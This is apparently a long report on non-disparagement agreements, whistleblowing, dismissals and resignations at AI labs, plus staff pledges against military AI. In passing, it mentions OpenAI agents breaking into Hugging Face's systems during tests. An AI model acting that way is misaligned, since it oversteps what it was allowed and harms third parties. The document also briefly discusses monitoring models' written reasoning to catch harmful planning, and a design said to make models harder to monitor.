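Wynn-Williams's case matters to people at AI labs even though she was not an AI researcher and her book is not mainly about AI. It shows that a large technology company will sometimes enforce a non-disparagement clause years after an employee leaves, and that it can get an order very quickly. An employee who knew only about Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, and Liguori, who broke her promise, would underestimate the risk, because the company backed down in both cases.

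### The four companies compared

In its AI Safety Index, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute scores companies on whether they rule out using secrecy and non-disparagement agreements against people who report safety concerns. The scores in the last row are from the January 2026 edition, as reported by AIWI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | On leaving, with severance; on joining in some countries | On joining | On leaving, with severance (Wynn-Williams) |
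| What they lost by refusing | Vested equity or the chance to sell it | Severance pay | The job | Severance pay |
| Was the clause itself secret? | Yes | Yes, in at least one agreement | No sign of it | Unknown |
| Company's later position | Dropped the clause and released most former staff | Dropped the clause; won't enforce it over safety concerns | Changed new contracts; won't enforce it against former staff | No public exception for safety concerns |
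| Known enforcement | Threats over equity | None | None | Arbitration order in 2025 |
| Index score out of 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

Google received its score of 7 ten months before its employees found the lifetime clause in their contracts. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a good score does not guarantee what the contracts say. A zero may likewise reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a harsher clause.

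OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all changed their terms around the time somebody made them public. Anthropic began changing its terms after the scandal at OpenAI but before Habryka's allegation, and announced the change only when he raised the matter. For staff who want a clause removed, publicity has so far worked better than private requests, although successful private requests might never have become public.

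### What signing shows about a person's integrity

There is good evidence that Kokotajlo has integrity, but it doesn't follow that the hundreds who signed lack it.

The more money departing employees lose by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, the less anyone, including the employer, can learn from the fact that someone signed. Suppose that 40 of 100 departing employees would speak out about a danger if they were free to. If refusing costs $2 million, and one of these 40 refuses while the other 99 employees sign, then 39% of those who signed would have spoken out, compared with 40% of the whole group. A signature is then almost no evidence either way. If refusing cost only $1,000, perhaps 30 of the 40 would refuse, along with six of the other 60. Only ten of the 64 who signed, or 16%, would then have spoken out, so signing would be a fairly bad sign about a person's willingness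 to speak out.

The hidden terms weaken the evidence further. An employee who knew about the clause from the start could have negotiated, saved money for when she left or worked elsewhere. OpenAI's staff found out when their equity was already at stake and they had as little as seven days to decide, so their decisions reflect those conditions more than their character.

Non-disparagement agreements may silence conscientious people more than others. Someone who breaks promises easily can sign, keep her equity and criticise the company anyway under a false name. Barnes cared about keeping her promises, and the former employee who asked for permission before revealing that he was free to speak was more scrupulous than most people would be. Both would probably score well on an integrity test. The same trait that makes them trustworthy with a lab's secrets made them more likely to honour an agreement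 that the lab should never have asked them to sign.

What people do once they can speak at little risk is better evidence about them than whether they signed a non-disparagement agreement. Hilton's signature, for example, would have been misleading. He signed when he left in early 2023, but in May 2024 he told the public about the agreement and why he had accepted it, and less than two weeks later he signed the insiders' open letter.

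Scholl and his co-authors applied a stricter standard to people who signed and then took jobs in which others relied on their independence. They considered it a serious breach of trust to take such a job without disclosing the agreement. Hilton thought this unfair without evidence that the agreement had affected the person's judgement. He pointed out that people in policy jobs already avoid attacking particular companies so as not to seem partisan, and that several of these jobs required them to give up their equity. Scholl and his co-authors replied that such evidence is almost impossible to find, because others can't tell whether a person is holding back criticism or has none.

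The authors have the stronger argument where the job involves judging OpenAI, because a conflict of interest matters even if the person resists it. But the secrecy term prevented people from disclosing the conflict. They could have declined the job or stayed out of decisions about OpenAI, though even an unexplained withdrawal might have hinted at the agreement.

An employer can get around the secrecy by asking every candidate whether she has promised not to criticise an AI company. A candidate who has made no such promise has every reason to say so. If she replies that she can't discuss it, the employer can infer that she has made one, and she hasn't broken her word. The list of canaries revealed little because most people who were free to criticise had no reason to post on it.

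## AI lab staff who spoke out, resigned or were dismissed, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, there have been a small number of cases in which AI lab staff resigned in protest, spoke out or lost their jobs. These cases are useful because a signature on an exit agreement is weak evidence of whether someone would report a danger.

Most of these people left and then warned the public in general terms. Far fewer disclosed a specific danger, though specific claims are much easier to check. If a former employee says that her lab cancelled a particular test on 3 March, a regulator can ask for the records, whereas a claim that the lab puts speed before safety gives the regulator only her opinion. There is no public sign that anyone asked these people beforehand whether they would report a danger, so the cases can't show who lived up to their stated intentions.

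### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote a memo about protecting the company's algorithmic secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board.

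By his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz repeats in *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department gave him an official warning for going to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Its official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers about six months earlier. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written his security memo. He also says the company questioned him before his dismissal about his team's loyalty and his actions in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman.

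Both explanations could be true. A company may look for a breach of confidentiality because an employee has annoyed it, and find a real one. Aschenbrenner is the only source for the details of these conversations. If his account is accurate, his case is a strong warning against assuming that internal reporting is safe, since few internal channels are more proper than a company's own board.

### The resignations and the open letter of 2024

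Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" and said he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities. He had therefore argued his case internally before making it public. His criticism concerned the company's priorities and did not expose a particular act of wrongdoing.

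Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Altman sat on the committee, so he was helping to oversee safety at the company he ran.

On 4 June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. Its 13 signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

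- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public.

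| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 (Google DeepMind) | 4 (all OpenAI) |
| Former employees | 6 (five from OpenAI, one from Google DeepMind) | 2 (both OpenAI) |

Four of the five current employees stayed anonymous, compared with two of the eight former employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. The former employees who gave theirs were Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler from OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar from Google DeepMind. This split is what one would expect if people feared for their jobs, but with only 13 people, chance alone would produce one at least this lopsided about 9% of the time.

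OpenAI said it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline would meet only part of the second request, because the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and an independent body.

Some former staff also complained about restrictions on what they could publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most work. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher who left that October, gave publishing constraints as one of his reasons. Researchers who can't publish their worries must either drop them or do something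 more drastic, such as resign.

In 2025 a group of former OpenAI staff turned to the authorities. Fortune names five (Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, Hilton and Kokotajlo) who signed both an open letter against the company's attempt to escape its nonprofit's control and a court brief accusing it of betraying its mission. They could be specific without revealing secrets because OpenAI's plan was already public. Someone concerned about an internal test result can seldom do this.

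### Departures and warnings in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product launch. The company gave a different reason, an accusation that she denied. Her earlier opposition is weak evidence of retaliation, even though the timing looks suspicious, because most senior safety staff have probably opposed a launch at some point.

The following month, researchers who worked on safeguards publicly resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026).

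Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

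By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Coxon and Robinson knew their companies well, and giving up well-paid jobs was evidence that they meant what they said. But a legislator who wanted to act on the word "broken" would still need to identify the specific problems.

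### A warning that management overruled

In 2026, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress cite this account from the New York Times. One of those members had written to OpenAI earlier, and the company's reply on 31 August did not mention the warnings.

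The two employees noticed a danger, judged it serious and told people who could fix it, as most people say in surveys they would. Their warning didn't prevent the break-in. Nobody has named them, and the public might never have heard about their warning if the break-in hadn't happened.

The case also shows why a lab that counts internal reports may misjudge how safe it is. OpenAI's staff had raised the warning internally, and the failure came afterwards, when executives weighed it against a launch date. Braver engineers would not have helped much unless one of them had also been willing to go outside the company.

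### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson says the three broke company policies and "the trust essential to our work".

All three had worked on AI safety for years. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a paper about monitoring models' reasoning, which they wrote with people from several organisations. Many models write out their reasoning in readable text before they answer, and a person or program that checks it can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful. The researchers wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could check.

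Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had asked METR, the evaluation organisation, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was its technical contact.

Each of the three has described the reason OpenAI gave.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
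| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He coordinated the work with directors and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak says he received the reason for his dismissal only orally, in a meeting with the head of safety, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects the accounts that Korbak and Wang posted online. Balesni's account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article Koch wrote with Alex Turner, who had resigned from Google, and Amber Scorah.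 They help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They deny having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about a design that supposedly made OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say they had no reason to leak the story because it damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but write that nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

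They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to let independent auditors work inside the company, and let staff go on discussing safety with outsiders. They also wanted written rules for such discussions, because they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for conduct that had been normal a month earlier.

Under the exit papers OpenAI used until May 2024, they could have lost their vested equity for publishing that letter. No published figure shows what they had at stake in 2026 beyond their jobs.

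### OpenAI's answer and how to weigh it

OpenAI responded the next day, saying the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". In an internal memo the company shared with TechCrunch, a research leader praised their work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that the company didn't directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

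More details of OpenAI's investigation emerged later that month. Constantin reports that the company had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to delete automatically. At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that OpenAI had also let examine the Hugging Face incident. Deleted messages can't show whether anyone shared a secret. People who work on security often use the setting routinely, though people also use it to hide things.

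OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little, since describing the information could reveal it and a detailed accusation could lead to a lawsuit. But those reasons don't explain why it gave Korbak no written explanation, and OpenAI could show its evidence in confidence to an independent reviewer.

The researchers' posts are weaker evidence of retaliation than they may seem. All three had posted in September about safety concerns or in favour of slowing the race to build more powerful models. But by their count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which took the same side. If half of the safety staff had posted something similar that month, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three people dismissed for unrelated reasons had all done so.

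It would be more revealing to know whether other employees had handled information in the same way and kept their jobs. OpenAI's account would be more believable if it had also dismissed people who told business partners or recruiters too much, and the dismissed employees' account would be more believable if it had punished only those who talked to safety organisations.

Koch and his co-authors see hypocrisy in the timing. On 12 September Altman had said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. At the end of the month OpenAI signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later it dismissed the man who had been METR's contact. OpenAI could reply that companies can welcome auditors and still control what each employee tells them, as they do with accountants. That is fair only if employees know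 the rules, and Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing them during the investigation.

### Were they whistleblowers?

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives called the three "apparent whistleblowers" in a letter to Altman on 29 October. Led by Greg Casar of Texas, they asked him to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They gave him until 13 November to answer.

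Neither side's account quite describes whistleblowing. The researchers say they did authorised work and disclosed nothing improper. OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information but has not said that the information exposed any wrongdoing or danger. They may have been whistleblowers, careless employees or people who lost their jobs despite doing them well.

Charlie Bullock, co-author of the article with the hypothetical cyberattack model, withheld judgement on the dismissals. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reproduces a comment in which he explains that Californian law generally protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knows of no law that would cover a disclosure to an outside safety organisation, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

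Whatever the three did, their dismissal can deter other people from reporting. An OpenAI engineer who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid METR altogether, and may assume that the company will want to look at her phone. If OpenAI acted for legitimate reasons, it could undo much of this damage by telling its staff exactly what they may share and with whom.

### Why the cases can't give a reporting rate

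Nobody knows how many AI lab employees have seen a danger, because those who see an alarming test result and say nothing don't appear in the news. The share who spoke out is therefore also unknown. If ten employees had disclosed specific dangers since 2024, for example, they could be half of the 20 who saw such dangers or 2% of 500.

The number of staff who reported a problem is uncertain too, because successful internal reports stay out of the news. If an engineer reports a failed test and her manager delays the launch, there is nothing for a journalist to write about. The public record therefore overstates how often reports lead to conflict rather than a quiet fix.

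News coverage can also create false patterns. Suppose 20 senior and 200 junior employees see a danger, and 10% of each group speak up, which is two senior people and 20 junior ones. If journalists cover both senior people but only two of the junior ones, senior staff make up half of the known cases but only 9% of those who spoke up.

Even the number of resignations is hard to interpret. More public departures in 2026 than in 2024 could mean that staff are more worried, but it could also reflect the labs' rapid growth or closer press coverage.

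### What the cases still suggest

The cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

| Case | Still employed? | What the person conveyed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes | A specific security risk, to the board | A warning, then dismissal for a different stated reason |
| Leike | Leaving | General criticism, in public | A new safety committee within weeks |
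| Right to Warn letter | 5 of 13 | General criticism and requests, in public | OpenAI pointed to its hotline |
| Two unnamed OpenAI staff | Yes | A specific gap in monitoring, to executives | Testing continued at speed |
| Coxon | Leaving | General warning, in public | Colleagues endorsed it |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Yes | Disputed | Dismissal |

People usually spoke publicly when they were leaving or had already left. The delay makes their information less useful, because labs release new models every few months and an engineer who waits a year may be describing a model that her lab has already replaced. Current employees have the most up-to-date information, and those known to have used it took it to management or the board.

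The effect of money is harder to assess, because only Kokotajlo has said publicly how much of his family's wealth he risked. Growing wealth could make staff more or less willing to speak out. Curi reports that competition for the best researchers has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who has already sold $20 million of shares can afford to lose another $2 million, but for a newer colleague that $2 million may be all they have.

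Staff seem more willing to speak when others join them. In June 2024, no serving OpenAI employee signed the Right to Warn letter by name. Two years later, more than 1,000 people at AI companies backed the Pacing the Frontier petition. A lab can keep building models after dismissing three researchers, but hardly after dismissing 394. The growth in support fits the experiment in Palermo, where students were far more likely to refuse a request after two others had refused it in front of them.

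However, a large group of people can express an opinion much more easily than it can reveal a fact. Hundreds of people can agree that the AI race is too fast, but only a handful may know that a particular model failed a particular test, and they can't hide among hundreds of others if they disclose it.

Senior researchers can also influence their companies without disclosing anything. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. OpenAI attributes its positions mainly to what it sees in its own technology, and executives also had political reasons to adapt. Surveys have found that people in more senior jobs report wrongdoing more often, but at AI labs senior staff could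 appear to speak out more often because the press is interested in famous names.

### Whether to leave or stay

In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on staff who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. One engineer had earlier weighed whether to stay or leave, and Bengio's call raises that question for the whole profession.

If many people followed his advice, the labs would lose scarce skills, and the public would learn from the departures how worried insiders are. But the labs would also lose the employees most likely to report a danger. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 staff would report a danger, and 20 of those 30 leave. Of the remaining 80, ten would report it, or 12.5%. If five randomly chosen employees saw a dangerous result and each decided independently whether to report it, the chance that at least one would do so would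 fall from 83% to 49%.

Staff can have influence at a company because they might leave. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. That pressure works only if executives believe the researchers would leave. A team could make the threat more credible by telling management in advance which decisions would cause its members to resign together.

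Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it "rises to the occasion". He adds that his decision is not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour they can verify.

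His reasons apply less well to an ordinary engineer. A director helps oversee the company's managers, but those managers can fire an engineer for annoying them. Executives overruled the two employees who stayed and warned about poor monitoring.

Christiano serves on the Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies to which Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter. The committee is far better placed than any journalist to ask for OpenAI's evidence against the three. If it finds out what happened and tells the staff, they will have a concrete reason to believe that someone with concerns can still achieve something by staying.

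## Public pledges put to the test at Google and OpenAI

At least twice, AI staff have made a public commitment and later had to decide whether to act on it. In 2018 several leaders of Google's AI work promised to have nothing to do with weapons that kill without human control, and eight years later Google gave the US military broad use of its models. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave unless the board resigned.

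The signatories of both pledges promised to refuse certain work or to resign, not to blow the whistle, and the disputes were already in the news when they had to choose. But someone who keeps such a promise can lose their job and their colleagues' goodwill, as a whistleblower can, so these cases are the closest the AI industry has to a comparison of stated intentions with conduct.

### What the 2018 pledge said

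The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that now publishes the AI Safety Index, announced its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* in July 2018. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the time of the announcement (Future of Life Institute, 2018).

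Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation. Its three co-founders, including Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, also signed, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018). Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist, signed too.

The pledge has no exceptions and no end date, but it doesn't define "support" or specify what signatories should do if their employer starts supplying such weapons. If a company sells a general-purpose AI model to an army, an engineer who adapts the model to pick targets has clearly broken the pledge, and an accountant in the company's advertising business probably hasn't. It is unclear from the text whether Dean and Hassabis, who led the work of making the model better at everything, have broken it.

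### From a ban on weapons to a classified contract

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology, according to Hassabis. Four years later, Google staff protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the US Defense Department. Thousands signed a petition, several people resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

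Google removed both bans on 4 February 2025 and announced the change in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) traces a later union drive among DeepMind's London staff to that decision.

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Google agreed in April. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that under the contract Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human control, but that experts consider this wording unenforceable. Google can't veto lawful military decisions and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who later commented on OpenAI's dismissals, thought OpenAI's Pentagon contract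 seemed to include a guarantee, missing from Google's, against some domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the contract.

*Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (Semafor, 2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified military work. One person involved claimed "almost total consensus against the programme in DeepMind", according to *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (The Irish Times, 2026), though petition organisers have an obvious reason to describe their support that way. The letter asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such work, but it didn't commit anyone to leave if he didn't.

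### Whom Alex Turner asked to act

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the months before the contract trying to stop it. He thought Google would tolerate losing 100 ordinary engineers but not a few people it couldn't replace, so he focused on senior figures who had already taken a public position. He later co-wrote the article defending the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

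He also wrote a 25-page alternative proposal for Google to offer the Pentagon. It required human control over each use of force, banned using AI to profile people who weren't already under investigation, and set up a review body under the chief scientist. Management could overrule this body, but a yearly report to AI staff would disclose any such decision.

| Whom Turner approached | What he asked for | What happened, by his account |
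|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A public statement backing Anthropic, which was resisting similar Pentagon demands | His office declined without giving a reason |
| Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade | A statement from him and from the association he leads | He agreed, and criticised the Pentagon on stage, but no statement followed |
| Jeff Dean | To use his influence against a deal | He signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but didn't take up the idea of heading the review body |
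| Demis Hassabis | To consider the proposal | He referred it to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a verdict |
| Google's lawyers | A court brief from Google itself | Google filed none, though Microsoft did |

Several senior managers assured Turner that Google would never sign such a deal. He sent them a memo arguing that it would, and doesn't think he persuaded them.

Turner left on 9 June with no other job and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He had been thinking about leaving since February and believes he would have stayed a few months longer if Google had refused the contract. The contract therefore probably brought his resignation forward rather than being its only cause.

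Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that a Google director also resigned over the contracts in June. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had publicly criticised the deal, resigned in October, as did Sofia Liguori. Kirsch considered Google's oversight too weak for military uses of AI, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, which relays BBC interviews. Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns. Very few people are known to have resigned, compared with the 600 who signed.

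### How far to trust the account

Turner tells readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh his account accordingly. Russell, Hassabis and Mark Nitzberg, who ran Russell's association at the time, don't appear to have answered him in public.

The exchange with Russell is the easiest to check because Turner recorded it. Russell spoke in Paris at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, two days before a Pentagon deadline for Anthropic. He called the pressure on the company an "extortion racket". He thought a poll of the association's members was likely and said it would try to hold one "if we have time", which is more cautious than the promise Turner described. Nitzberg was more definite, telling the audience that the association would ask its members' opinions. A show of hands was almost unanimous in favour of a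 statement.

Turner says the poll never took place. By his account, Nitzberg said that the association needed more time and was unsure which principle to cite, and that Anthropic had by then made its own statement. Lack of time is a fair excuse for missing a deadline two days away, but Google didn't sign for another two months.

Turner's judgement of Dean rests on an inference. He is "comfortable guessing" that Dean never threatened to resign, because he would otherwise expect the contract to contain at least some binding limits. The strength of that inference depends on how likely a threat was to work. Suppose that, before anyone saw the contract, there was a 50% chance that Dean had made a threat, and that without one there was a 5% chance of binding limits. If a threat had a 90% chance of producing limits, their absence lowers the chance that he made one to about 10%. If a threat had only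 a 40% chance of producing them, the chance that he made one falls only to about 39%. The 40% assumption seems at least as reasonable, because the Pentagon was refusing such limits to everyone and Turner himself believes it would have rejected his proposal. Google could still have walked away, as he points out, but Dean may have asked for that and been refused.

### Did the signatories break their word?

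Hassabis defended the 2025 change in an interview before the contract existed. He said "Nothing's changed about our principles," arguing that they had always been based on benefits substantially outweighing the risk of harm. He added that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments.

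Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, replies that Hassabis himself announced the changes. Turner is right about the text. Staff can hold a company to "we will not build weapons", whereas "we will weigh the benefits" leaves the answer to whoever does the weighing. Hassabis may sincerely believe he applied the same test in both years, but Google still withdrew a specific promise.

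His stronger argument is that someone who has earned the company's trust is "at the table" when a safety question comes up and can help decide it. He once tried to negotiate a semi-independent structure for DeepMind, but Google refused. He told his biographer that lines drawn years in advance will probably be in the wrong places, and that even a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch".

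Some evidence suggests that internal objections can work at Google. In February 2026 it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. But Turner asks what having an insider involved in decisions achieved in April, when the contract contained no binding concession. He adds that such an insider faces the same pressure as a board and also has shares and friendships to lose. Outsiders can't settle the question because they would rarely hear about a deal that Hassabis quietly prevented.

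Whether anyone broke the 2018 pledge depends on the meaning of "support". There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used Google's models in a weapon that chooses its own targets, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models are too large and slow to run inside a drone. If "support" means knowingly helping to build such a weapon, the signatories have kept their word so far. Turner uses a broader definition, which includes improving a model that one's employer supplies to a military that wants autonomous weapons, after the employer has given up the right to restrict how the model is used.

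The broader reading fits the pledge's purpose better. An army that uses a model on a classified network won't tell the supplier how it uses the model, so a signatory who waits for proof of a forbidden use may never have to act. But reasonable people could have signed intending the narrower meaning. Turner thinks a signatory who stays should either explain how staying is consistent with the pledge or say that they no longer hold to it, which is a much smaller demand than resignation.

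Dean left Google in August 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he and several colleagues were starting a company in which Google would invest. Pichai had tried to keep them, but they reportedly wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the contract. The departure is consistent with the pledge, but people often leave large companies to found small ones, though seldom with their old employer as an investor. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive at the same time and stayed as chairman.

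### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned that day. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, resigned the same night, before they could know how many others would back them.

By Monday staff were signing a letter to the board. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft unit under Altman and Brockman. They said they would do so imminently unless every director resigned and the two men got their jobs back. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted three days earlier to remove Altman.

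OpenAI employees who left would have lost much less money than it seems, because Microsoft publicly promised to match their pay if they joined. Staying under the existing board could also have lost them money, since they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Someone with $2 million of shares to sell had good reason to want Altman back, whatever she thought of the board's complaint. The money at stake therefore encouraged people to sign, whereas Kokotajlo's equity was a reason for him to give in.

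Staff also had social reasons to sign. Business Insider later reported that hardly anyone had wanted to work for Microsoft and that some employees had felt pressured to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said on a podcast in 2024 that staff had been led to see only two outcomes, his immediate return or the company's collapse, and that people were afraid to oppose him. She was a party to the dispute, but once nine in ten employees had signed, their colleagues could easily see who hadn't.

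Altman returned within five days, so nobody learned how many would have left. The board never fully met the staff's conditions, because one director, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat, but the signatories stayed anyway. It would be pedantic to call this a broken promise, since they got the outcome they wanted, but it suggests that few of them had treated the wording as binding.

Signing didn't commit anyone to resigning, so a signature is weak evidence of what any individual intended. The letter still worked as a threat because the directors didn't have to believe everyone. If only a third of the signatories had meant it, OpenAI would have lost more than 230 people. The three researchers gave much better evidence of their intentions by resigning first, though all of them returned with Altman.

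### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's existing Pentagon contract barred the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both limits by a Friday afternoon. If it refused, it stood to lose a $200 million contract and be labelled a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also threatened to force it to comply under a law meant for national emergencies.

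Anthropic refused the day before the deadline, and the Pentagon applied the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement that Friday and said the agreement protected the same limits, though some analysts doubted this. Altman later called his handling of the agreement "opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic sued over the label. The Next Web reports that a federal appeals court upheld it in September by two votes to one and that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

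Anthropic's refusal is a clear case of a company keeping a commitment at its own expense, but the commitment was narrow. Anthropic was willing to go on working for the military, and Turner, who admires its stand, notes that its chief executive still doesn't know what part, if any, its model Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. A reputation for keeping promises also has commercial value, which offsets some of the cost. Anthropic's leaders made this decision, so it gives little evidence of whether the company's employees would defy them.

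### What separates kept commitments from unkept ones

| | 2018 weapons pledge | OpenAI staff letter | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Broad, with "support" undefined | A specific threat, softened by "may" | Two uses excluded by contract |
| Trigger | None stated | The board's refusal to resign | A demand with a deadline |
| Others acting | Few, at different times | Over 90% of staff within days | The company acted as one body |
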